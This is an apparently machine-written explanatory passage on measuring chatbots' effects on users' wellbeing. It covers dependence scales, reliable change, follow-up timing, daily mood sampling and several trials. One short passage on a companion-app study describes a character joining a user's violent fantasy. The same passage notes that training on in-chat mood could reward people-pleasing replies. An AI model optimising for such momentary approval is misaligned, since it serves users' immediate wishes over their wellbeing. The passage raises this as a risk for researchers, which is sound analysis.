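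The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which belongs to the addiction group, has 11 items on preoccupation with ChatGPT, loss of control and impaired daily life. Its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. A later paper, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, describes the scoring inconsistently, giving four answer options but a maximum total of 55, which 11 items can reach only with five options. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item scale for Chinese college students that also covers using the chatbot to change one's mood. An eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* covers excessive trust in a chatbot's answers and difficulty managing without it. This scale has no clinical cut-off, so researchers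 can use it to rank people by score but not to identify who has a problem.

Researchers have measured emotional dependence on chatbots by rewording questions about dependence on other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI, which 981 people completed. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) answered an item of this type, "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". Someone who relies on a chatbot for work emails could agree with that without any emotional attachment, and very few people in that study used chatbots for companionship. Agreement with another item, about being unable to bear losing access, is harder to explain by convenience.

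*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Many used scales adapted from ones for social media, smartphones or computers, and one took seven of its items from a scale of fast-food addiction. Some scales add together answers that mean different things. A person who finds it hard to stop using ChatGPT may have a problem, but someone who always prefers it for finding information may just find it useful. Researchers who copy the criteria for gaming or gambling addiction also assume that problematic chatbot use takes the same form.

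*Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports that these scales mostly have good internal consistency, with alphas of 0.87 to 0.92 for several common ones. The same review calls for more evidence that the scores predict later problems, mean the same thing across groups and respond to change. More than half of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used college or university students. For now, a high score is a good reason to ask whether someone is losing sleep or avoiding friends, but it doesn't establish that they are. If a group's average stays flat for a month, the scale may have missed a change.

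A baseline for dependence is also hard to set, because people cannot depend on a chatbot they have not used. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline included any dependence that had already developed. The average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. With most people close to the minimum, the scale could record an increase but hardly any decrease. It also would have been little help in comparing participants with people who had no chatbot.

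### How large a change has to be

A large study can detect average differences too small for any individual to notice. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 5 points on the PHQ-9, a difference of about 0.44 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used a neutral voice version of ChatGPT ended 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjustment for time spent chatting. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) but was about 0.05 SD.

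A small average does not prove that everyone changed by a small amount. An average improvement of half a point could mean that one person in 20 improved by ten points and the others stayed the same. To count such people, researchers need to know how much an individual's score can move through measurement error alone. They use the reliable change index:

(later score − earlier score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

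The SD multiplied by √(1 − reliability) is the standard error of measurement, the typical error in a single score. The √2 accounts for error in both scores. If nothing has really changed, the index falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so researchers call a change reliable when the index lies outside that range.

For an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, √(1 − 0.84) is 0.4, so the standard error of measurement is 2 points. Multiplying by √2 gives 2.83, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 5.5. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a person's score has to change by at least 6 points for the change to count as reliable. Ines's drop of 6 gives an index of −2.12, just beyond the −1.96 cutoff.

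Ines's drop would not count as reliable with slightly different inputs. The averages and spreads that Kroenke and colleagues report for each diagnosis imply an SD of about 5.8 among their 580 interviewed patients. The threshold is then 6.4, so Ines would need a drop of 7. With an SD of 5 and the alpha of 0.89 as the reliability, 5 points would be enough. A claim that 40% of users "reliably improved" therefore means little unless the developer gives the SD and reliability used. The index also doesn't show what caused a change. Among 1,000 people whose depression did not change, about 25 would be classed as reliably improved and another 25 as reliably worse.

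The minimal clinically important difference is a separate threshold, meant to mark the smallest change that matters to the person. The 2004 study of older patients set it at 5 points on the PHQ-9. This figure was two standard errors of measurement, and was not based on asking patients what mattered to them. One standard error was therefore 2.5 points, so by the formula above, a reliable change in those patients would take about 7 points. A 5-point change could thus count as important while still being within the range of measurement error.

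Researchers can instead ask people whether they feel better and measure how much the scores of those who say yes have changed. But in the Beck Depression Inventory studies described earlier, the scores of people who felt "the same" often dropped by several points too, so a drop of that size is not enough to show an improvement that people notice. Whatever threshold researchers use, they also need to read the individual answers, because an important change can have little effect on the total score. If someone's answer about suicidal thoughts goes from "nearly every day" to "not at all", their PHQ-9 score falls by only 3 points.

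### The choice of scale partly decides the verdict

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and the results were mixed. After adjusting for time spent chatting, people who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (by 0.03 points on the four-point scale). However, they were also slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT (by 0.06 points on a five-point scale) and had lower scores for problematic use. Whether personal conversations appeared helpful or harmful therefore depended on which outcome was measured, and the differences are too small to strongly justify recommending or discouraging them.

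Across all versions, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether it caused either change.

Symptom scores are also an imperfect guide to how people live. Among Kroenke and colleagues' patients, PHQ-9 scores correlated at 0.73 with a general measure of mental health, but only 0.52 with social functioning and 0.39 with days lost to illness. A correlation of 0.52 means the two measures share about 27% of their variation, so it is common for one person to have fewer symptoms than another but a more restricted social life.

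Life satisfaction can take longer to change than symptoms, or change in the opposite direction. Someone who leaves an unhappy relationship after talking it over with a chatbot may be more depressed and lonelier for months, and still judge a year later that their life is better. None of the depression and anxiety scales in the table measures autonomy, the sense of making one's own decisions, so developers have to measure it separately. Ines could be sleeping well, with a PHQ-9 score of 4, and still be unable to answer a message from her former partner without asking the chatbot what to write.

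### Several outcomes and one plan

Measuring several outcomes gives a more balanced picture of a chatbot's effects, but it also raises the risk of a false positive. If a chatbot has no effect, each comparison still has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. With four independent outcomes, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 12, it is about 46%. Scores for depression, anxiety and wellbeing tend to move together, which lowers these probabilities, but they stay above 5%.

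Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Care*, registered a trial of an AI mental-health app with about 2,000 Mexican women in distress. Their four main outcomes are the WHO-5, the GAD-7, the PHQ-8 and a four-item stress scale. They planned to measure outcomes at three points after the start, which allows up to 12 comparisons. Because these choices are public, the team cannot later claim that a fifth scale was a main outcome all along. But in the public entry they did not rank the four scales or choose a main measurement date, and their detailed analysis plan is not public.

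A team can reduce the remaining risk of a false positive by naming one scale and one date as decisive, or by requiring stronger evidence for each result. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with four outcomes each needs a p-value below 0.0125. A preregistered study can still use a poorly chosen scale. A company could register the PHQ-9, which measures symptoms of depression, as its only outcome and report the result honestly without ever learning that its users had become dependent on the chatbot.

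### Children and adolescents

Kroenke and colleagues tested the PHQ-9 on adults. Researchers have since tested it and the GAD-7 with teenagers, and there is an adapted version of the PHQ-9 for ages 11 to 17. There is less evidence for younger children. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas above 0.9 for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 among Chinese pupils in Grades 4 to 9, whose average age was 12. This shows that the pupils' answers were consistent, but not that a nine-year-old can judge how many of the past 14 days were bad, or that a score of 10 means the same for a child as for an adult. The Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale is an alternative for ages 8 to 18, with separate forms for children and parents.

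The UCLA scale was made for young adults. In Maes and colleagues' database, 17% of the studies that used it involved adolescents and fewer than 1% involved children. Researchers more often give children the Children's Loneliness Scale, which has 16 scored items and a test–retest correlation of 0.76. Maes and colleagues judged that half of the items, such as "I'm good at working with other children", do not measure loneliness. If a chatbot made a child more confident about group work, the loneliness score could improve even though the child felt just as alone. In one American study that followed children from Grade 3 to Grade 5, average scores were only partly comparable between the two grades, so some apparent change may come from growing older.

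Wang and colleagues also tested a scale of problematic AI use on 19,484 of these pupils, one of the largest tests of any such scale. They adapted the scale from a smartphone addiction questionnaire and kept eight items. The items worked similarly for boys and girls and for pupils aged 9–10, 11–12 and 13–15. But many pupils had the lowest possible score, so the scale distinguishes poorly between those with few problems and those with none. The team based its proposed threshold of 20.5 out of 32 on the same answers and did not check it against clinical interviews. All the pupils came from one Chinese city. They answered only once, so the study cannot show whether scores change when a pupil's problems do.

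Parents and teachers can report on children who are too young to answer for themselves. They can complete the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, a common measure of emotional and behavioural problems, for children from early childhood, whereas the self-report version starts at age 11. They may also notice things a child leaves out, such as tantrums, missed homework or a friend who no longer visits.

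Parents' and teachers' reports have their own distortions. A parent can see that a teenager stays in her room but not whether she is sad, and a parent who is depressed or dislikes chatbots may see more problems than others would. A teacher sees the child only at school, often among 25 others, and after the summer a different teacher may fill in the second questionnaire. Teenagers may also answer differently if they expect an adult to read their answers. This is one reason to collect answers as Wang and colleagues did, directly through the survey system and with no teachers present.

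Parents and children often disagree about how the child is doing, and averaging their answers can hide a real difference. If a 13-year-old says she feels less lonely since she began talking to a companion app, and her mother says the girl has stopped seeing friends, both may be right. A research team needs to keep the two reports separate and decide before the study which one will be the main result.

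## Follow-up surveys after a conversation

A scale measures a person at one point in time, so researchers also have to decide when to use it. To study a single conversation, they usually survey each person three times: shortly before the conversation (baseline), within minutes of its end (immediate), and days, weeks or months later (delayed).

Subtracting the baseline from a later score gives the change from baseline. As in the break-up trial, researchers can then subtract the control group's change over the same period:

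effect = (later score − baseline) in the chatbot group − (later score − baseline) in the control group

Suppose a chatbot group averages 50 out of 100 on a wellbeing scale before the conversation, 58 right after it and 54 three weeks later. The control group averages 50, 51 and 54 at the same times. The effect is 7 points right after the conversation and zero three weeks later. Someone who saw only the chatbot group's scores would report a lasting gain of 4 points.

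### Asking again or asking people to look back

Three weeks after Ines's night-time chat, a researcher could ask her how lonely she feels and compare her answer with the one she gave before the chat. The researcher could instead ask her whether the chatbot helped. To answer that accurately, she would have to compare how she feels now with how she felt that night, which she may remember poorly, and with how she would feel if she had never opened the app, which she has no way of knowing.

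Her answer may also depend on what she thinks the researcher wants to hear. Anyone in a chatbot study can guess that "yes, it helped" is the welcome answer. The welcome answer is less obvious when the question is about loneliness, but a participant who remembers what the study is about can still lean towards it. A control group cancels this bias only if its members are just as inclined to please the researcher. People who spent the time talking to a chatbot about something else probably are, but people on a waiting list have less reason to be.

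When a survey repeats a question, people's standards can shift between the two dates. After several long talks about her friendships, Ines might realise how isolated she has been and answer "often" where she would once have put "sometimes". Her loneliness score would get worse although nothing in her life had changed. If she is instead asked to look back and compare the two dates, she judges both by her current standard, which avoids this error. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask both kinds of question, as long as they report the answers separately.

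Other events between the conversation and the survey, such as a new job, flu or a visit from her sister, can also affect Ines's answers. In a randomised trial, such events happen about equally often in both groups, so they make the scores noisier without favouring either group. If the survey instead asks Ines to look back and judge whether the chatbot helped, she has to separate its effect from that of the other events herself.

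### A trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest test of this design with a general-purpose chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial of 2,302 UK adults, recruited online in July 2025 to be broadly representative of the population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

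The team randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed a personal problem from the chosen area with the model. These eight groups combined three on/off settings: whether the model was told to put particular emphasis on safety, whether it was told to give specific, actionable advice, and whether it saw the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, an active control of about 256 people, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

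Participants filled in ten wellbeing questionnaires before the chat, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The team raised the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 for the last survey, and about 95% of people completed it. That rate is unusually high, so dropout could have distorted the comparison only slightly, and there was no sign that some groups lost more people than others.

The team combined the 90 questionnaire items into a single wellbeing score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the differences below are roughly in standard deviations. Brackets show 95% intervals.

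| Difference in wellbeing change | Right after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice minus hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Followed advice minus did not, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed advice minus did not, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared, and the interval rules out an average benefit from discussing a problem rather than a hobby larger than about 0.04.

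The immediate figures may understate how much people's moods changed, because some of the questionnaires, such as the WHO-5, normally cover the past two weeks. The combined score also captures only 27% of the variation in people's answers, so a change confined to sleep or work, for example, might barely affect it.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse, using the PHQ-2 and the GAD-2, a two-item version of the anxiety scale. They counted people who crossed the usual threshold of 3 and people whose score rose by at least 2 points. Roughly 6–8% of each group deteriorated by these criteria, with no clear difference between conditions. Without a control group, the chatbot could have appeared to harm more than a hundred people.

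The lack of a difference is only limited reassurance because the hobby group was so small. Chance alone could move the gap between the two rates by about three percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed an increase from 7% to 9%. It was also far too small to detect a rare crisis.

### Why the advice gets no credit for the gain

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model also made many suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had acted on its advice.

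People who followed the advice about a personal problem improved more than those who did not, by 0.11. In the hobby group, people who took up the model's suggestions also improved more than those who did not, and the gap was if anything larger (0.17). A developer with data only from the advice groups could not make this comparison, and might conclude that the advice worked and that more people needed to follow it.

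The random assignment does not remove bias from this comparison, because people chose whether to follow the advice. Someone ready to change her life may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better three weeks later, whatever the suggestion was. Luettgau and colleagues add that some people may report both compliance and improvement because they believe the researchers expect it.

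The timing of the gap is also evidence against the advice having caused it. People who later followed the advice had already improved more by the end of the conversation, before they could have acted on it. The gap then widened by 0.06 in the advice groups and by 0.04 in the hobby group. Following suggestions of any kind may have helped over those weeks, but the trial cannot separate that effect from differences between people who did and did not follow them.

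The personalisation result is firmer because the team assigned it at random. When the model had people's details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 SD higher. The extra followers are unlikely to explain that gain, because they were only 4.1% of people and would each have had to improve by about 1.2 SD to raise the average that much. Even with personal details, the advice groups did no better than the hobby group.

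The results looked more favourable when participants were asked to look back. At the follow-up, they rated on a five-point scale whether "the advice you followed" had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice scored about a point higher than those who had not, in both the advice groups and the hobby group. Part of that gap comes from the wording, since people who followed no advice can't easily agree that the advice they followed helped. Even without that comparison, the followers' ratings would have suggested a considerable benefit, but they were just as favourable when the advice concerned a hobby.

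The compliance figures are also self-reported, so participants may have misremembered what they did or counted something they had already been planning to do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded a decision involving real money. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, talking to another participant, or getting no advice.

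Participants found the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 SD) and its advice more convincing (by 0.91 SD). Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could be due to chance. When AI or human advisers named a sum, it averaged about £36 for both, so similar advice may explain the similar donations. The experiment shows that people can think highly of advice without any visible effect on what they do. But making a single donation is very different from dealing with a troubled marriage, and the experiment does not show that Luettgau and colleagues' participants exaggerated.

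### Change from baseline and difference from control

Luettgau and colleagues describe their immediate result in two seemingly contradictory ways. In the abstract they write that receiving personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". In the discussion they write that conversations "temporarily boosted well-being" and that the effect faded within two to three weeks.

Both can be true, because the first statement compares the advice groups with the hobby group and the second compares people with their own baseline. If the hobby group rose by 0.15 after the chat and the advice groups by 0.06 (invented figures), every group would feel better than before, but the advice groups would still be 0.09 behind. A headline saying that AI advice makes people feel worse would then be true only relative to the hobby group. A developer deciding whether advice does more good than ordinary chat needs the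 difference from control. Ines would also want to know whether she is likely to feel worse than when she started.

At the follow-up, both groups were roughly back at their starting point, according to the discussion. That makes a lasting benefit from either conversation less likely but does not rule one out, because wellbeing might have fallen without any conversation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which part of the benefit of an AI programme was that it buffered students against a decline in some positive feelings. Comparing students only with their own baseline can miss this kind of benefit.

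Conversely, every group can change for reasons that have little to do with the treatment being tested. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's used answers from a long intake survey, and a third's had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because of repeated exposure and much less because of personalisation. A company that had tested only the version with memory could easily have attributed these changes to the memory.

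### How far one conversation generalises

Luettgau and colleagues' trial is good evidence that a single advice session with GPT-4o improves the average adult's wellbeing little more than a chat about hobbies does. It is much weaker evidence about the people clinicians worry about most. Participants came from the general population, mostly raised fairly low-stakes issues and were paid to talk for 20 minutes. Ines, by contrast, wrote on a night when she could not sleep, and may write again every night for months.

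The replies were also safer than those of the ordinary product, because a second model checked each one for harmful advice and had GPT-4o replace any it flagged. After the study, the team judged that 0.09% of the replies could have been harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had access only to what participants had entered that day, whereas current assistants can draw on months of earlier conversations.

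The choice of control group is the hardest limitation to assess. A hobby chat keeps many things equal, including attention, the novelty of the study and the pleasure of a responsive partner, so the comparison isolates what discussing a problem adds. But talking about a hobby may also be good for people, and the model's suggestions may lead them to paint or play football. Advice that helps no more than a hobby chat might therefore still help more than no conversation. A tenth group that had no conversation would have tested this.

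### Three weeks with a companion app

A single session is a poor model of how people use companion apps. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 and uploaded screenshots to prove they had done the task. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished.

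Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. But with about 78 people in each group, a trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.45 SD or more. An effect the size of those in the advice trial would have gone unnoticed.

In each survey after the first, Guingrich and Graziano asked Replika users whether the chats had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to the chatbot, such as consciousness or feelings, gave more favourable answers, with a correlation of 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21. They also used an 18-item scale of social health, which asked about users' friendships and social life without mentioning Replika. There was no significant link between scores on that scale and how humanlike users thought the chatbot was.

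One explanation is that people who see a chatbot as a companion also believe it does them good, whether or not it does. But the analysis compared people's levels of social health rather than their changes since day 1, so someone who started low could have improved considerably without affecting the result much.

Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers sent a final survey to everyone who had completed it. They report 133 replies but count 65 in each of the two groups, which makes 130. In the Replika group, 22% had kept chatting after the study, while 62% of the control group had kept playing word games. Six of the Replika users and 26 of the word-game players were still doing so when surveyed.

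This is evidence against three weeks of daily use being enough to make most people keep using a companion app. But these participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. Continued use is also not the same as dependence, though one of the six remaining Replika users could still have a serious problem. The last survey also asked about social health, but its main results cover only continued use, so they do not show whether any social effect appeared or faded after people stopped.

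### Choosing the interval

The right delay before a follow-up survey depends on how the chatbot is supposed to help. If it calms people down, the effect should be visible within the hour and may be gone the next day. If it persuades someone to repair a friendship, she needs time to contact the friend and get a response, so an immediate survey will miss the benefit. It may instead show that she feels worse, since facing a problem can be unpleasant.

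In several trials, the conclusion depended on when participants were surveyed. In the Replika trial, the chatbot group felt a stronger wish for company or support than the word-game group on day 7 (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but not on day 21. Researchers would have found a clear effect if they had stopped after one week, but none if they had surveyed participants only at the end. It is also unclear whether the effect was good or bad, since wanting company may lead people to see friends or may just mean that they feel the lack of it.

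Effects can also appear late. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which some participants deactivated AI for a time. Two weeks after they resumed their usual use, they were still less lonely than the control group. Differences in participants' sense of competence and autonomy were not significant when the deactivation ended and became significant only at this later survey. These differences may have needed time to develop, but a result found in only one of two surveys could also be due to chance, so it needs replication. Akbulut and colleagues last measured outcomes on the fifth day, right after the final conversation, so their trial cannot show whether any effects persisted.

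Waiting longer makes a fading effect much harder to detect. Suppose a conversation improves mood by 0.2 SD and the effect halves every week. After one week it is 0.1 SD, and after two weeks it is 0.05 SD. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size. Each group would need 400 people right after the conversation, 1,600 after one week and 6,400 after two. More participants also drop out when the delay is long.

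The delay before the survey must also be at least as long as the period the questionnaire covers, which is two weeks for the PHQ-9. A single delayed survey cannot show when a change happened. In the advice trial, the gap of 0.09 might have closed the same day or only in the second week.

Researchers can survey people on several dates if they choose in advance which survey will give the main result. For someone like Ines, they could ask about her mood the next morning and, a week later, about contact with her sister. They could give her the PHQ-9 after three weeks and use that as the main result. In a last survey at six months, they could ask whether she still talks to the chatbot at night and whether she has anyone else to talk to.

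## Repeated measurement in daily life

In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people repeatedly answer a short questionnaire on their phones, often for a week or two. The questionnaire may have one question about mood or more than a dozen questions. For example, a message might ask a participant how low and how lonely she feels right now and whether anyone is with her, which might take her 20 seconds to answer. EMA could have shown roughly when the wellbeing gap in Luettgau and colleagues' advice trial closed.

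Some studies collect reports once a day, as the AI deactivation trial did, and others collect them many times a day. Prompts at random times sample the whole waking day, and participants can't prepare for them. Prompts at fixed times, such as nine every evening, are less disruptive and make days comparable, but they miss what happens at other times, such as one in the morning. An event can also trigger a prompt, so a chatbot study might measure mood when a chat opens, when it ends and an hour later. Event prompts catch moments that random ones usually miss, but on their own they don't record the rest of the day.

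Researchers can combine these schedules. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) sent 626 European adults seven prompts a day at random times within set windows, and up to ten more when an activity tracker detected that they had been sitting, walking or running. Each survey had 8 to 17 questions and took about two minutes.

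Because the questions are about the present moment, people don't have to remember a whole fortnight. The answers also come in a known order, so researchers can see whether Ines's loneliness rose before or after a long chat. They can also compare her answers with her own usual level, which matters because a mood rating of 4 out of 10 is high for someone who usually reports 3 but low for someone who usually reports 7.

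### Why more reports help, up to a point

A single answer reflects both how a person usually feels and how they happen to feel at that moment. Suppose mood scores have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1.0. Half is between-person variance, which comes from lasting differences among people, and half is within-person variance, which comes from each person's ups and downs. Averaging several reports reduces only the second half:

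variance of a person's average = between-person variance + within-person variance / number of reports

The table shows the result and the number of people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. That number is calculated with the rule of thumb used for follow-up surveys.

| Reports per person | Variance of the average | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
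| 1 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 14 | 0.54 | 214 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 207 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 202 |

Collecting 14 reports from each person nearly halves the number of participants a study needs, but collecting another 14 reduces each group by only seven more people. Almost all the remaining variance comes from differences between people, which asking the same people more often can't reduce.

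The formula also assumes that a person's ups and downs are independent from one report to the next, but someone who feels low at noon often still feels low at three. If neighbouring reports correlate at 0.5 around a person's usual level, and the correlation halves with each further step, 14 reports are worth only about five independent ones. Spreading the prompts over two weeks is therefore better than packing them into two days.

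Researchers can reduce the number of participants further by starting the prompts before people get the chatbot. Subtracting each person's average in this baseline period from their average afterward cancels lasting differences between people. With 14 independent reports in each period, the variance of the change would be 0.5/14 + 0.5/14, or about 0.07, and the trial would need about 29 people per group. That is a best case, because it assumes that nobody's usual mood drifts for other reasons and that the chatbot affects everyone equally.

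### Between people and within one person

Repeated mood reports can show that heavy users feel worse than light users, even though each person feels better on days when they use the chatbot more. In this invented example, three people rate their mood out of 10 on two evenings.

| User | Evening with less chatting | Evening with more chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 minutes, mood 6.5 | 20 minutes, mood 7.5 |
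| Ben | 20 minutes, mood 4.5 | 40 minutes, mood 5.5 |
| Carla | 40 minutes, mood 2.5 | 60 minutes, mood 3.5 |

Each person's mood is one point higher on the evening when they chat for 20 minutes longer, which is the within-person association. The between-person association has the opposite sign, since average mood is two points lower for every additional 20 minutes that a person chats on average. A researcher who analysed all six evenings together without separating them by person would find mood about 1.2 points lower for every additional 20 minutes of chatting, and might conclude that chatting makes people unhappy.

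Researchers separate differences between people from changes within a person by subtracting each person's average from their daily figures, then analysing the averages and the daily deviations separately. The within-person result can't be due to anything about a person that stays the same over the study, such as personality or a long illness, but it can still be due to things that change from day to day. For chatbots, the most troublesome of these is mood before the chat.

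Suppose Ines's mood is usually 7 in the evening. She opens the chatbot on evenings when her mood is 3, and an hour later it has risen to 5. Her mood after a chat is then two points lower than on her other evenings, but two points higher than just before the chat. Neither comparison measures the chatbot's effect, because on an equally bad evening without it she might have recovered to 5 anyway, or to 6 after ringing her sister.

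Low mood is a confounder because it can lead a user to open the chatbot and also tends to persist. If she was prompted to rate her mood before she started chatting, researchers can compare that evening with others when her mood was equally low but she didn't use the chatbot. But she may have stayed off the chatbot on those evenings because a friend was visiting, which could also have affected her mood.

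### Mood reports inside a companion app

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected repeated mood reports from 102 adults who had already used role-play companions, which are chatbots that stay in character as, for example, a mentor, a romantic partner or a villain. The team built its own platform, modeled on the popular companion service Character.ai. For seven days, participants rated their mood with an emoji at their first login and after each of two five-minute stretches of chatting. They then stopped for a week. They completed the PHQ-8 depression scale at the start, after the week of use and after the week without it.

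Deng and colleagues sorted people into four groups by depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood tended to rise over the day's three reports, clearly so in three of the groups. Depression scores fell during the week of use in the two groups that started with the highest scores, but in one of these, which had ten members, they rose again after use stopped. The researchers interpret the pattern as short-term relief that can mask a longer-term decline.

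The data give little support for the second half of that interpretation. The study had no comparison group, so regression to the mean could explain at least part of the earlier fall in the two high-scoring groups. The rebound was measured in ten people, and its reported statistics are inconsistent, since a Z value of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040.

All the mood reports also came during use, so they can't show how anyone felt an hour later. Reports made so soon after a reply may work much like ratings of it. In Deng and colleagues' examples, one user's mood fell from 5 to 3 after a character refused a sexual request, and another's rose from 3 to 4 as a character joined in a violent fantasy. The team thought such shifts depended more on whether users felt they had got what they wanted than on whether the content was risky. A developer who trained a model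 on mood in the middle of a chat could end up rewarding the same replies that users would give a thumbs-up.

### A peer, a chatbot or a journal

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) combined daily surveys with a loneliness scale, and the two produced different results. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. One group texted another first-year student they did not know, a second chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team designed as an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. All three groups answered a short survey every day and completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

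Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the peer group felt similar relief. But loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by only about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A developer who measured only mood after each conversation would have judged Sam about as good as a fellow student.

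Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the peers' did, so a lack of empathy in its messages can't explain the result. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suggest that people may feel less lonely when they can also care for someone. The trial did not test this by varying who could give support, and a peer differs from a chatbot in other ways, such as being able to invite someone to a study group. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory, and a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial may therefore have partly measured the start of an acquaintance.

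With about 99 students in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Sam and the journal only if it was around 0.4 SD or more, so it could have missed a small benefit. Most students were not very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. UBC notes that the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that chatbots might help people with fewer chances to meet others, such as some older adults.

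The same laboratory surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. 404 Media reports that increases in chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and that increases in isolation predicted more chatbot use to a similar extent. Repeated surveys can show that each change predicts the other over time, while a single survey could show only that chatbot use and isolation are correlated. They can't rule out a third cause, and Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, warned against calling the pattern a spiral because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

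### Randomising every occasion

The UBC team randomised each student once, for the whole fortnight. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise the same person on every occasion and measure a short-term outcome soon afterwards. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that an ordinary trial estimates the effect of a whole programme on later outcomes, whereas a micro-randomised trial estimates the effect of a single component at a particular moment. Researchers would randomly choose what Ines received on each bad evening, so over many occasions her earlier mood would not favour one option over another.

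Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, used this design to test text messages based on two kinds of psychotherapy. Every day for 60 days, the system randomly sent each of 373 adults one of six kinds of tip or no tip, at a random time between 9 am and 6 pm. Three hours later, it asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. One kind of tip encouraged people to look for something positive in a difficult situation, and another was about relationships.

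No kind of tip raised mood by more than 0.06 points on average, and the results were compatible with a benefit of at most about 0.16 points, or 0.08 SD. Two kinds of tip, when sent in the morning, seemed to help people in poorer health. This could be a useful lead, but Figueroa and colleagues examined many combinations of message, time and person, so some were likely to look effective by chance.

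Mood rose over the first two weeks and then levelled off. Without the daily randomisation, the team might have attributed the rise to the tips. The 373 people were one arm of a larger trial, whose 1,121 participants reported about 25% fewer depression symptoms after 60 days. The arms that received tips did not differ significantly from the arm that received only the mood questions and related messages.

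Statisticians call what these trials estimate a causal excursion effect:

effect of an option = average outcome if people get that option now − average outcome if they get the reference option now

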